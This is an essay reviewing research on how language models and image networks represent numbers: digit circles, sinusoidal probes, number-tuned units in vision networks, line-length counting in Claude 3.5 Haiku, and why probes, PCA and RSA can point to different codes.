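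Resistance to noise doesn't explain why the digits are decimal, which Levy and Geva attribute to the training text. An experiment by Fu and colleagues supports their explanation. They trained small models from scratch on addition in three number bases. In the base-10 models, linear probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10. In the base-15 models, the readable remainders were for 3, 5 and 15. The base-16 models had no readable remainders, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of smaller numbers that share no divisor above 1. The cycles therefore seem to depend more on how people write numbers than on quantity itself.

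Training also affects whether a cyclic code develops. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two models trained on multiplication. One learned with implicit chain of thought, a method that gradually removes the written intermediate steps during training. It represented the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. Cycles of 10, 5 and 2 produce this shape. The other model, trained with ordinary fine-tuning, showed no obvious pattern.

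### Probes built from waves

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that earlier probes were inaccurate because of flaws in the probes, not because models represent numbers imprecisely. They studied the input embeddings for 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each number has only one embedding, so a probe has to identify numbers that were absent from its training data.

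Their sinusoidal probe is

f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x),

where x is the embedding. W_in reduces the embedding to 100 values. S is a fixed table of sines and cosines at many frequencies, with a column for each number from 0 to 999, and W_out mixes them into another list of 100 values for each number. The probe multiplies the two lists term by term, adds up the products, and picks the number with the highest total. It can identify an unseen number because the waves already determine that number's column in S.

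The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect in almost every model, and it did better than probes for n, log n and binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, so its success isn't a result of having many weights. But the comparison with the probes for n and log n is somewhat uneven, because their predictions have to land within half a unit of the right number on a single scale, while the sinusoidal probe can combine 100 values.

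In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999, and these embeddings seem to matter for arithmetic. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted them until the probe read them correctly, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. But a wave-like code isn't necessary for arithmetic. OLMo 2 32B gets only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, even though its embeddings have little wave structure and the probe does poorly on them.

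Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to hidden states and to ordinary text, including recipes, dates, word problems and medical codes. Their probe is

f(x) = Sᵀ (W_in x), with S_jn = a_j sin(φ_j + f_j n).

Each value in W_in x now corresponds to a single wave, and training sets the wave's height a_j, starting point φ_j and frequency f_j. The earlier probe could mix waves freely, so this one is a stricter test of whether the code consists of waves.

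Across six models from the same three families, both sinusoidal probes were usually more than 90 per cent accurate on numbers left out of their training. Accuracy below 80 per cent occurred mostly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most of the other layers, which suggests that the model represents numbers in much the same way from layer to layer.

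Number embeddings are also similar across model families. RSA showed that the distances between them were more alike across models than the distances between randomly chosen tokens. Štefánik and colleagues ranked the frequencies in eight models' embeddings by strength and found that the same 63 were strongest in every model. They chose 63 because it was the longest list shared by all the models, but with roughly 500 frequencies to choose from, such a match would be extremely unlikely by chance. The similarity may not extend to whether remainders can be read from the embeddings, because Fu and colleagues prove that strong cycles do not guarantee this.

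Sixty-three frequencies are also far more than the helix has. Slow waves can trace any smooth curve, including a bent number line, so a sinusoidal representation isn't necessarily a code for digits. The accuracy of these probes shows that the hidden states identify each number precisely and in a regular way, but not that every wave corresponds to a digit.

The same probes can find earlier parts of a long number. Llama 3 splits 123456789 into the tokens 123, 456 and 789. At the last token of such a number, a probe could recover the token just before it with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and was close to zero for a token five positions back. TunedLens, a general tool that translates hidden states into predicted tokens, recovered earlier tokens only about half the time, and none from more than two positions back.

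In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial sums, but probes trained on artificial sums did poorly on ordinary text. Much of the other evidence for digits and cycles comes from bare numbers or prompts such as "a + b =", so probes from those experiments might not work on a news article, even if the model represents numbers the same way there.

### Other codes and other kinds of number

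Levy and Geva concede that models may represent the same number in other ways besides its digits, and a simple calculation suggests that they do. If a model had only one circle for each of three digits, a linear probe could explain about 63 per cent of the variance in n, because a digit's value jumps from 9 to 0 while its position on the circle moves smoothly. Linear probes for magnitude often explain much more. In those cases, the hidden states contain either a line as well, as in the helix, or enough shorter cycles to reconstruct one.

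A model with both could answer different questions from different parts of its hidden state. This might explain why log-compressed distances describe the broad layout from 1 to 1,000 well but the numbers around 100 poorly. In GPT-J, too, the first principal component rises smoothly from 0 to 99 and then jumps at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only two-digit numbers for this reason, so it is unclear whether the helix continues unchanged above 99.

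The evidence also comes almost entirely from whole numbers. Levy and Geva expect the digit code to extend to fractions but did not test this. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a hand-designed encoder that covers a wider range of numbers. It uses cycles with periods from 0.001 to 10^12, each ten times the last, and adds components for log-magnitude and sign. Nobody has shown that a model trained on ordinary text learns a comparable code for numbers like 0.47 or −12.

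The cycles could also depend on the training language. Štefánik and colleagues tested models trained mainly on English and note that Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands. If the cycles come from written numerals, a model trained mainly on those languages might have different long periods, but its short periods should still be 2, 5 and 10.

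## The case for units tuned to particular numbers

A picture of seven dots contains no digits, so a network has to derive the number from the dots. Most of the evidence for place codes in artificial networks comes from such images, although an influential early study found a summation code instead. The most detailed example of a place code in a language model also involves a count, the number of characters so far in a line of text.

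### Number units in image networks

In *Emergence of a ‘visual number sense’ in hierarchical generative models*, Stoianov and Zorzi (2012) trained a small network to reconstruct 51,200 unlabeled images, each containing up to 32 objects. They then tried to predict the activity of each unit in the second hidden layer from the logarithms of the number of objects and of their total area. Some units' activity varied with the number of objects but barely with their area.

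These units formed a summation code, in which the logarithm of the number of objects explained 82 per cent of the variation in their average activity. A linear classifier that read the whole layer was right 93 per cent of the time about whether a new image had more objects than a reference number (8 or 16). Its errors followed Weber's law, with a Weber fraction of 0.15, similar to that of human adults. The fraction stayed between 0.13 and 0.17 when the researchers controlled for size, total area, shape or density.

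The network computed number in two steps. Most units in the first layer responded to a small spot that differed from its surroundings. Each number unit in the second layer combined signals from many of these units over one part of the image, while a few units that tracked total area inhibited it. More objects and larger objects both raised the combined signal, and the inhibition offset the effect of size.

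The training images made number easy to find. *Once upon a time there was complex numerical estimation* points out that the objects were rectangles that never overlapped. Little besides number varied from image to image. Stoianov and Zorzi themselves asked whether the result would hold for natural images, where number is less prominent.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories. They then showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 items, in three sets. One set had dots of about the same size, another kept total area and density constant, and the third varied the shapes but kept the outline around the group constant. Each set had seven images for each number used.

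A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) but not between image sets, and if the effect of number did not depend on the set. In the final layer before classification, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6 per cent) met these conditions. The number to which each unit responded most strongly ranged from 1 to 30, and was six or fewer for 78 per cent of them.

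The tuning curves resembled those of neurons in Nieder's monkeys. They widened as the preferred number grew on an ordinary number axis (r = 0.96), but their width was nearly constant on a logarithmic axis. Bell curves fitted better on all three compressed axes than on the ordinary one, but, as in the monkeys, the fits did not show which compressed axis was right.

To test whether the units carried enough information to match numbers, Nasr and colleagues trained a second, small network to judge from the units' responses whether two images had the same number of items. On new images it was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it was wrong, the units' response to their preferred number was 91 per cent of its level on correct trials, a smaller drop than in the monkeys, where the figure was about 70 per cent. The test shows that another network can use these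 units to judge number, but not that the original network uses them to recognise objects.

Nasr and colleagues also concluded that summation units were irrelevant. Only 0.5 per cent of the final layer met their definition, and removing such units from the last three layers reduced matching accuracy only from 81 to 77 per cent. But their definition was narrow, because a summation unit had to prefer 1 or 30 and a straight line had to explain more than half the variation in its tuning curve. A unit whose response was proportional to 1/n would respond less to each larger number but wouldn't qualify, because a straight line explains only about 46 per cent of its variation over these numbers. Of the 1,243 selective units that preferred 1 or 30, only about 190 counted as summation units, so some of the rest may have been summation units with strongly curved responses.

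### Tuned units without training

Networks don't need training on photographs to have units tuned to number. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues took AlexNet, an object-recognition network, and randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer, which destroyed the visual patterns that training had built into the filters. They showed the network 1 to 30 dots, again in three image sets, and still found units tuned to number.

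In the full study, published in 2021, the same group traced the tuned units to combinations of earlier-layer units whose responses rise or fall with number, according to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021). The group also found that the tuned units could support a number comparison task even when total area or item size conflicted with number.

This origin matches the older computer models in which summation units feed tuned ones. It seems to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that tuned units don't need summation units, but the two groups studied different networks, and Nasr and colleagues' definition may have excluded many relevant units.

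### Why the units disappear in larger tests

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a statistical mistake had made units in object-recognition networks appear tuned to particular numbers. They repeated Nasr and colleagues' test on the same kind of network with more images. They also applied it to an untrained network and to one they trained to classify the number of items in dot images. The table shows the main results, with Nasr and colleagues' original figure in the first row.

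| Network | Test images | Images per number | Selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | Three dot sets | 21 | 9.6% |
| Trained on objects | Three dot sets | 60 | About 2% |
| Trained on objects | Three dot sets | 240 | 0% |
| Untrained | Three dot sets | 21 | 12.8% |
| Trained on number | Three dot sets | 300 | About 60% |
| Trained on number | Dot sizes 50% more varied | 300 | 0% |

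Zhang and Wu blamed the original result on using only 336 images to test 37,632 units, but that can't be the whole explanation. A unit whose responses were pure noise would pass the test about 1 per cent of the time, however many images or other units there were. So the original 9.6 per cent is far too high to be chance, and the final figure of zero is lower than chance would produce.

A better explanation is the requirement that image set have no significant effect. A unit slightly affected by area, density or shape often passes this test when there are few images but fails when there are many, because more images allow the test to detect smaller effects. Suppose a unit's average response differs slightly between the three image sets, and the variance of those averages is 1 per cent of the variance among responses to images of the same number and set. With 336 images, the test would detect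 this difference about 16 per cent of the time. With 3,840 images, the number at which Zhang and Wu's figure reached zero, it would do so more than 99 per cent of the time, and the unit would then fail however strongly it responded to number.

Zhang and Wu showed that hardly any unit in the object-trained network is completely independent of the other visual properties, but the units may still carry information about number. When they increased the variation in dot size, their number-trained network had no selective units left by this test, yet it still chose the right number from 16 options for 64.2 per cent of the images. That was well below its 95.6 per cent on the usual images but about ten times the rate for guessing.

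The criticism still weakens the original claim. Nasr and colleagues described the units as abstracting number from visual appearance, and finding no significant effect of other visual properties in a small sample is poor evidence of that. A useful measure would compare the share of variation in a unit's response explained by number with the share explained by the other properties, because in large samples these shares don't change systematically with sample size.

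*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) comes closest to a reply. It used 600 images of zero to four dots, 120 per number, and found that 10.47 per cent of units were selective. Zhang and Wu's results suggest that the figure should have been less than 2 per cent with that many images. But the range of numbers was much smaller, and Nasr and Nieder had added random noise to the network's units because every empty image was identical. Noise makes small effects of the image set harder to detect, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

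Nasr and Nieder also compared their network with an untrained one. The untrained network had more selective units (16.91 per cent), but more of them preferred the smallest or largest number, as summation units would. The untrained units' average responses were much less reliable, with a standard error of 0.35 compared with 0.043 in the trained network. Training on objects therefore seems to make number tuning more reliable and less concentrated at the ends of the range.

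Silencing the units that preferred zero made a classifier worse at recognising empty images, while silencing the same number of other units did not. The classifier had learned to read number from these units, so the result shows which ones it relied on. Like the matching test, it doesn't show whether the object-recognition network uses them.

### Number without selective units

Dots look nothing like the photographs these networks train on. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, therefore used computer-generated images of everyday objects for both training and testing. They trained one kind of network to recognise the objects, another to classify images by how many objects they contained, and a third to do both. They tested single units with 1,000 images for each of 16 numbers.

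In the object-trained network, 0.39 per cent of the final-layer units met Nasr and colleagues' criterion for number selectivity, and most of these preferred 1. In the number-trained network, only 0.05 per cent met it, and all of these preferred 28 or 30. Yet this network could classify number far better than chance, including for objects it had never seen. Brandes and colleagues conclude that it represents number in a pattern of activity across many units.

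That conclusion fits the evidence, but the very low percentages again come partly from the test. They are below the 1 per cent expected from noise, so nearly all the active units must have responded differently to different image sets. A unit can have a clear preferred number and still respond more strongly to bottles than to doughnuts. Zhang and Wu's figure of 60 per cent came from a network trained on all the image sets used in the test, whereas Brandes and colleagues trained on one set and tested on that set and two others.

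Other evidence against relying on selective units doesn't depend on this criterion. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, tested object-trained networks on photorealistic scenes. Brandes and colleagues report that units selected with dot images did no better than chance at identifying the number of objects in the photorealistic scenes, and that number could be decoded more accurately from the other units when the selective ones were left out. So the units that look most like number neurons may be little use outside dot displays, even in a network that carries information about number.

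The two studies disagree about object-trained networks, since Brandes and colleagues could decode little about number from theirs. They suggest that their task was harder because it used 16 closely spaced numbers instead of six widely spaced ones. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) also found that groups of units encoded number in a trained AlexNet. Comparison with an untrained version showed that this code depended on experience.

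### How training on number changes the units

If a network has number-tuned units before it learns about number, its learning might build on them. Mistry and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons*, using a network with layers modelled on the visual cortex and the intraparietal sulcus, a parietal region involved in number. Training the network to identify the number of dots substantially changed its units' tuning and produced sharply tuned units in the parietal layer. When the researchers disabled the units that had been tuned before training, the trained network could still represent number, so those units weren't essential.

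This makes the units in untrained networks less important than they first appear. They show that tuning arises easily from a random mixture of rising and falling signals, but a network that has to judge number can build its code from other units. That code can still be a place code. *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (Thompson, 2024) describes a network with two processing streams, like those of the primate brain, that could count unfamiliar objects. The network developed bell-shaped tuning on a logarithmic axis, like that of neurons in macaque parietal cortex.

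### Counting characters in a line

Language models also have to keep counts. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict the line breaks too. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts them.

In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but it needs nine characters including the space and only eight remain, so the model predicts a line break. If the element is tin instead, the word fits and the model predicts it. The model isn't given a character count, so it has to work out the length of the current line from its tokens, infer the width from earlier lines, and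 compare the space left with the length of a word it hasn't yet produced.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the model's hidden states. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an r² of 0.985. The hidden states were arranged quite differently from the straight number line that this result alone might suggest.

The first sign came from a crosscoder, which describes hidden states as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Among ten million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten whose activity depended smoothly on the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The features for longer counts covered wider ranges, much as number neurons with larger preferred numbers do. The researchers compare these features with place cells, neurons that become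 active when an animal is in a particular place.

They then averaged the hidden states at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. In those six dimensions, the averages form a single twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three. Position along the curve depends only on the count, so the curve is a one-dimensional manifold, even though it bends through six dimensions.

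Several attention heads build the curve together. Each first-layer head estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. A single head's output lies almost along a straight line in the space of the counts, but the heads respond over different ranges, so their sum curves. Five first-layer heads predicted the count with an r² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

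### Comparing the count with the line width

The model has a second curve for the width of the line, which it computes at the line-break tokens. To calculate how much room is left, it has to compare a position on one curve with a position on the other.

An attention head makes such comparisons by turning the hidden state at the current token into a list of values called a query, and the hidden state at each earlier token into a list called a key. It multiplies the two lists term by term and adds the products. The larger the total, the more strongly the head attends to that earlier token. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for line width, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly greater than i. As a result, the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

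A single circle shows why this works. Put count i at the angle ωi and width k at the angle ωk, where ω sets how far the angle turns for each character. If the head turns the count forward by a further ωε, the sum of products is

cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is greatest when k − i = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width. The real curve has more dimensions than one circle, which makes the peak narrower.

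In the model's hidden states, probe directions for matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After one attention head transformed them, the best-matching pairs had a similarity close to 1, and the width in those pairs was slightly larger than the count. Another randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so it can't give the exact distance alone. Other heads use different offsets, so their outputs change most over other distances. The sum of three heads' outputs distinguishes distances across the whole range.

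Near the end of the network, the space left on the line and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the tokens that fit from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real data, it gave an AUC of 0.91. Given a random case with a line break and a random case without one, the boundary ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time.

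### Tests of whether the model uses the curve

To test whether the curve matters, the researchers removed the dimensions that contain it from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. Removing the same number of random dimensions did not have this effect.

They also changed the count in the aluminium example. They subtracted the average for 42 characters from the hidden state and added the average for another count, over three neighbouring layers, and adjusted the previous token to match. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. A similar edit to the estimate of the space left also worked. These edits are more specific than the removal test because they set the count to a chosen value, but the reported edits all use this one sentence.

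Another test used the string "@@", which in a common format for listing changes to computer code marks a place where counting might need to restart. Some of the counting heads attend to it as well as to line breaks. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer favoured a line break. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly strings used in code or as separators, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads generally had a larger effect on the prediction.

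### What a curve gains over a straight line

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one straight direction would not be enough. The first is that an attention head can't rotate a single direction, only scale or shift the values along it, so comparing count and width amounts to multiplying them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, while the same count and a width of 100 give 4,200, although the second line has far more room. Even if either value is scaled or shifted, the product for a given width only rises or only falls with the count, so it can't peak when a particular number of characters remain.

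An MLP can compare two numbers encoded along a straight line by subtracting one from the other. But attention weights tokens by multiplying queries and keys, and a curved code is much more useful for that operation.

The second reason is resolution. For the model to distinguish 42 from 43 despite noise, their hidden states must be some minimum distance apart. If the hidden states for 150 counts lie on a straight line with that spacing, the ones for large counts are very long. Language models also rescale hidden states between layers, which largely removes differences in length and leaves differences in direction. After rescaling, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees, or about 1.2 degrees per count. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep every hidden state about the same length while placing neighbouring counts further apart.

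Using a separate dimension for each count would also keep the counts distinct, but it would take 150 dimensions, and neighbouring counts would be no more similar than ones far apart. A small error in the estimate could then produce a completely different hidden state. The six-dimensional curve is a compromise that uses fewer dimensions and keeps nearby counts similar.

Hidden states for nearby counts are similar and those for counts further apart have negative similarity, but at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. They reproduced it by placing 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same pattern of similarities. One would therefore expect ringing when many tuned responses are packed into few dimensions,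 and it needs no separate explanation in terms of number.

### Tuned features and waves as one code

The ten features and the curve describe the same hidden states. For most counts, two or three neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths locate a point on the curve between them. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the hidden states from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature. They call this correspondence a duality. The features are easier to find automatically, while the curve gives a simpler account of what the attention heads do.

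The tuned features alone are weaker evidence for a place code than they might seem. A crosscoder is trained to keep few features active at once, so it tends to divide any smooth curve into short overlapping pieces. The features are also directions in the hidden state, not single neurons. The stronger evidence is that PCA, which has no such objective, found a curve with ripples, and that the model's attention heads rotate that curve.

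A tuned code can also be made of waves. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the ripples with 150 points around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps the five strongest components of the similarity pattern. When similarity depends only on distance around the circle, the components are sines and cosines. The five kept here are a constant, a sine and cosine that repeat once around the circle, and a sine and cosine that repeat twice. The same hidden states could therefore look like tuned units to one researcher and periodic features to another.

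This code uses longer waves than the digit-wise code, which needs a period of 10 to identify the units digit. A bell-shaped feature that covers about 20 characters, with a standard deviation of 5, averages out a 10-character wave until less than 1 per cent of it remains. Features that wide can represent roughly how long a line is, but they are almost useless for telling whether the count ends in 2 or 7. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 that other researchers found for numerals therefore can't come from broad tuned features like these.

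### From counts to numerals

Gurnee and colleagues studied a running character count, not numerals, and the two differ in ways that probably affect how a model represents them. The model estimates the count from token lengths, and after layer 1 their probes were typically off by about five characters. A numeral such as "57" is exact from the start, and a representation that preserves its digits helps with exact arithmetic. The character count is closer to numerosity, since the model has to estimate the number of items without a symbol for the answer. In the human recordings, few neurons were selective for both dots and numerals.

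Some features of the character count also appear with numerals. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar rippled curves, with the same kind of widening, for the years of the twentieth century. Wurgaft and colleagues' curve for ages is another example. Years and ages are numerals, but they also have a natural order and a limited range, and models' tasks often depend on which ones are close together. In these ways they are more like character positions in a line of text than numbers to be added.

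Studies of arithmetic give only hints of tuning. The neurons that respond to totals from 900 to 999, which Baeumel and colleagues assign to the hundreds digit, could equally be broadly tuned units. Testing totals just outside that range could distinguish the two. A tuned unit's response should fall off gradually on either side of its preferred number, while a unit for the hundreds digit should respond much less to 899 than to 901.

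The most direct test of the character-counting code would be to give the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the numerals from 1 to 150 in ordinary sentences and see whether its hidden states for the numerals follow a similar curve. If they did, researchers could replace the model's representation of the character count in a line with the corresponding point from the numeral curve and check whether the line break moved. A successful replacement would show that the model can use the same code for numbers it reads and numbers it counts.

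## Why studies of similar models report different codes

Researchers have found evidence for several codes in the same few models. In the Llama 3 family alone, Cacioli found log-compressed distances, Levy and Geva found digit circles, and Kadlčík and colleagues found waves. These results are compatible if a hidden state can hold more than one code, in which case the method and the choice of numbers can determine which one a study finds.

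### An artificial code with two parts

Suppose a network represents each whole number n from 1 to 999 with seven values. One is 2.34 log₁₀ n. The other six are cos(2πd/10) and sin(2πd/10) for each digit d, which place the units, tens and hundreds digits on separate circles. For 375, the logarithmic value is 6.02, the units digit 5 is at (−1, 0), the tens digit 7 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and the hundreds digit 3 is at (−0.31, 0.95).

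Multiplying the log part by 2.34 makes it vary as much as one circle does over the numbers 1 to 999. Log magnitude then accounts for a quarter of the total variance, and the digits account for the rest. The code has no noise and no line along which the numbers are evenly spaced. The hand-designed encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* uses similar components.

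A digit probe would read every digit of every number correctly, so a researcher using one would conclude that the network has a digit-wise code.

The result of a regression probe favours whichever scale the probe is trained to predict. A probe trained to predict log n is exact, but one trained to predict n still explains about 93 per cent of the variance, although nothing in the code spaces numbers evenly. The log part alone would explain 76 per cent, and most of the rest comes from the hundreds circle, which the probe uses to straighten the logarithmic curve. This is one reason to be careful with probes such as those of Yuchi and colleagues, whose target was a logarithm. It may also explain why AlQuabeh and colleagues found more even spacing with PLS, which uses the numbers as its target, than with PCA.

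PCA would suggest a logarithmic number line, because the first component explains 32 per cent of the variance and has a correlation of 0.97 with log n. The digits account for three times as much variance as log magnitude, but that variance is divided among six directions, so none of them stands out.

RSA results depend on which numbers the researcher compares. The table shows PCA and RSA results for the artificial code on three sets of numbers. The middle column uses the 25 of Cacioli's 26 numbers that are below 1,000. The RSA rows give ordinary correlations between squared distances.

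| | 1 to 999 | Cacioli's numbers | 100 to 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log magnitude's share of the variance | 25% | 63% | 2% |
| First component's share of the variance | 32% | 71% | 26% |
| First component's correlation with log n | 0.97 | over 0.99 | 0.81 |
| RSA, logarithmic distance | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| RSA, evenly spaced distance | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| RSA, digit distance | 0.57 | 0.50 | over 0.99 |

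The network appears to have a logarithmic code when tested with Cacioli's numbers and a digit-wise one when tested with 100 to 199, even though its code is the same in both cases. Between 100 and 199, the logarithm hardly changes, while the units and tens digits go through all their values.

PCA gives a less clear result for 100 to 199. The first four components are almost equal in size and together trace the two circles. The first component still has a correlation of 0.81 with log n, because one direction across the tens circle is negative for tens digits 0 to 4 and positive for 5 to 9. A component can therefore appear to follow magnitude when it mostly reflects a digit.

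The type of correlation can also change which code fits best. The squared distance on one digit circle is never more than 4, but the log part can contribute up to 49, so a few pairs that include very small numbers strongly affect the first column. Comparing the ranks of the distances, as Cacioli's RSA does, would reduce the influence of those pairs and put digit distance ahead over 1 to 999, but it would not change which code fits best in the other two columns.

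### How the choice of numbers decides the answer

A narrow range of numbers makes it hard to tell a logarithmic scale from an even one. A straight line explains 99.2 per cent of the variance in log n over the whole numbers from 100 to 200, but 76 per cent from 1 to 1,000. It explains only 58 per cent for Cacioli's 26 numbers because they are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes them a good choice for comparing the two scales.

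These numbers are a poor choice for detecting a units cycle. Of the 16 above 10, all except the number 15 are multiples of 10. In 105 of the 120 pairs those 16 form, both numbers have the same units digit, so a units circle would add nothing to the distance between them.

Cacioli planned to test for periodic structure only if logarithmic and related distances explained less than 20 per cent of the variance at most of the main layers. The lowest figure was 68 per cent, so the test never ran. Cacioli took this as evidence that there was no periodic structure left to explain, but the artificial code shows that this doesn't follow. That code contains three complete digit circles, yet with Cacioli's numbers below 1,000, logarithmic distance explains about 95 per cent of the variance in squared distance, so the planned test would not have run on it either.

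The opposite choice of numbers can make magnitude harder to detect. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a linear term fitted closely for numbers below 100, but they did not compare it with a logarithmic one. Cacioli's later study found that logarithmic distance fitted poorly for numbers from 70 to 130, as expected from the third column.

Studies also examine different tokens and layers. Cacioli's main test used the number's own token in the later half of the layers. AlQuabeh and colleagues used the equals sign after the number, and found that the first principal component explained the most variance at layer 3 in Llama 2 and Mistral. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* reports that number embeddings are well ordered in shallow layers and lose this order in two phases. In Llama 3.1, it links the loss to the model's use of context and its preparation of the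 next token. Two studies can therefore report different codes for the same model and both be right about the layers they examined.

### Features with little variance

The size of the log part in the artificial code was arbitrary. Halving it would reduce log magnitude's share of the variance from 25 to 8 per cent, but a later layer could still recover log n exactly by doubling one weight. PCA and RSA results depend on how much a feature varies, which may have little to do with how much the network uses it.

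*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly non-linear. The network learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the linear feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the non-linear one about 5 per cent. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the linear feature and almost no sign of the non-linear one.

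Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was misleading too. It made a network trained on both features look much like one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), includes an example related to number. Two networks that computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

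Part of the bias came from the order of learning, since features that a network learns first tend to take up more variance. If language models learn rough magnitude before exact digits, magnitude could dominate PCA and RSA results for that reason alone. Nobody has shown that language models learn in this order, and the experiments that found the bias used much smaller networks.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) also points out that RSA gives the same score whether two sets of hidden states lie along the same directions or one is a rotated copy of the other. Two models can therefore match closely in RSA even if a probe or an edit that works on one would fail on the other.

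### A periodic peak without a readable remainder

Evidence for cycles can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often look for cycles in a Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly a list of embeddings repeats at each period. A peak at period 10 suggests that the network groups numbers by their units digit, but Fu and colleagues prove that the peak can appear without this grouping.

Their theorem says that a linear probe can do better than chance at reading the remainder when n is divided by T only if the embeddings have power at period T or its harmonics. But even embeddings with arbitrarily high power there can limit the probe to an accuracy barely above chance.

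The reason is that the spectrum depends only on the average embedding for each remainder. A probe also needs numbers with the same remainder to be close together. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with embeddings that are single values,

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋,

where n mod T is the remainder and ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. A determines how far apart the averages are, and B determines how widely numbers with the same remainder are spread. Changing B has no effect on the power at period T.

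With T = 10, A = 5 and B = 0.03, 37 lies at 35.09, close to 47 at 35.12 and further from 38 at 40.09. A linear probe can separate all ten units digits. With B = 31, 37 moves to 128 and 47 to 159, and the number closest to 37 is now 41, at 129. For the numbers 0 to 999, a linear probe can now identify the units digit at most 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent from guessing, although the peak at period 10 is exactly as high as before.

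The same thing happened in networks trained on text. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, including a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They then trained linear probes on the embeddings for 0 to 999 and scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

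The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its probes scored at chance. The Transformer's probes scored 96 for telling odd numbers from even ones and 85 for identifying the units digit. The numbers in each LSTM group were spread so widely in some directions that the groups overlapped. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's scores to 85 for odd and even numbers and 39 for the units digit.

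The peaks may come largely from how often numbers occur. Even without a network, a list of number frequencies has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues also trained a Transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as before. The peaks remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. When they moved real sequences of numbers into unrelated text, the units-digit score fell from 85 to 29. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but reading a remainder with a probe also depends on the contexts in which numbers appear.

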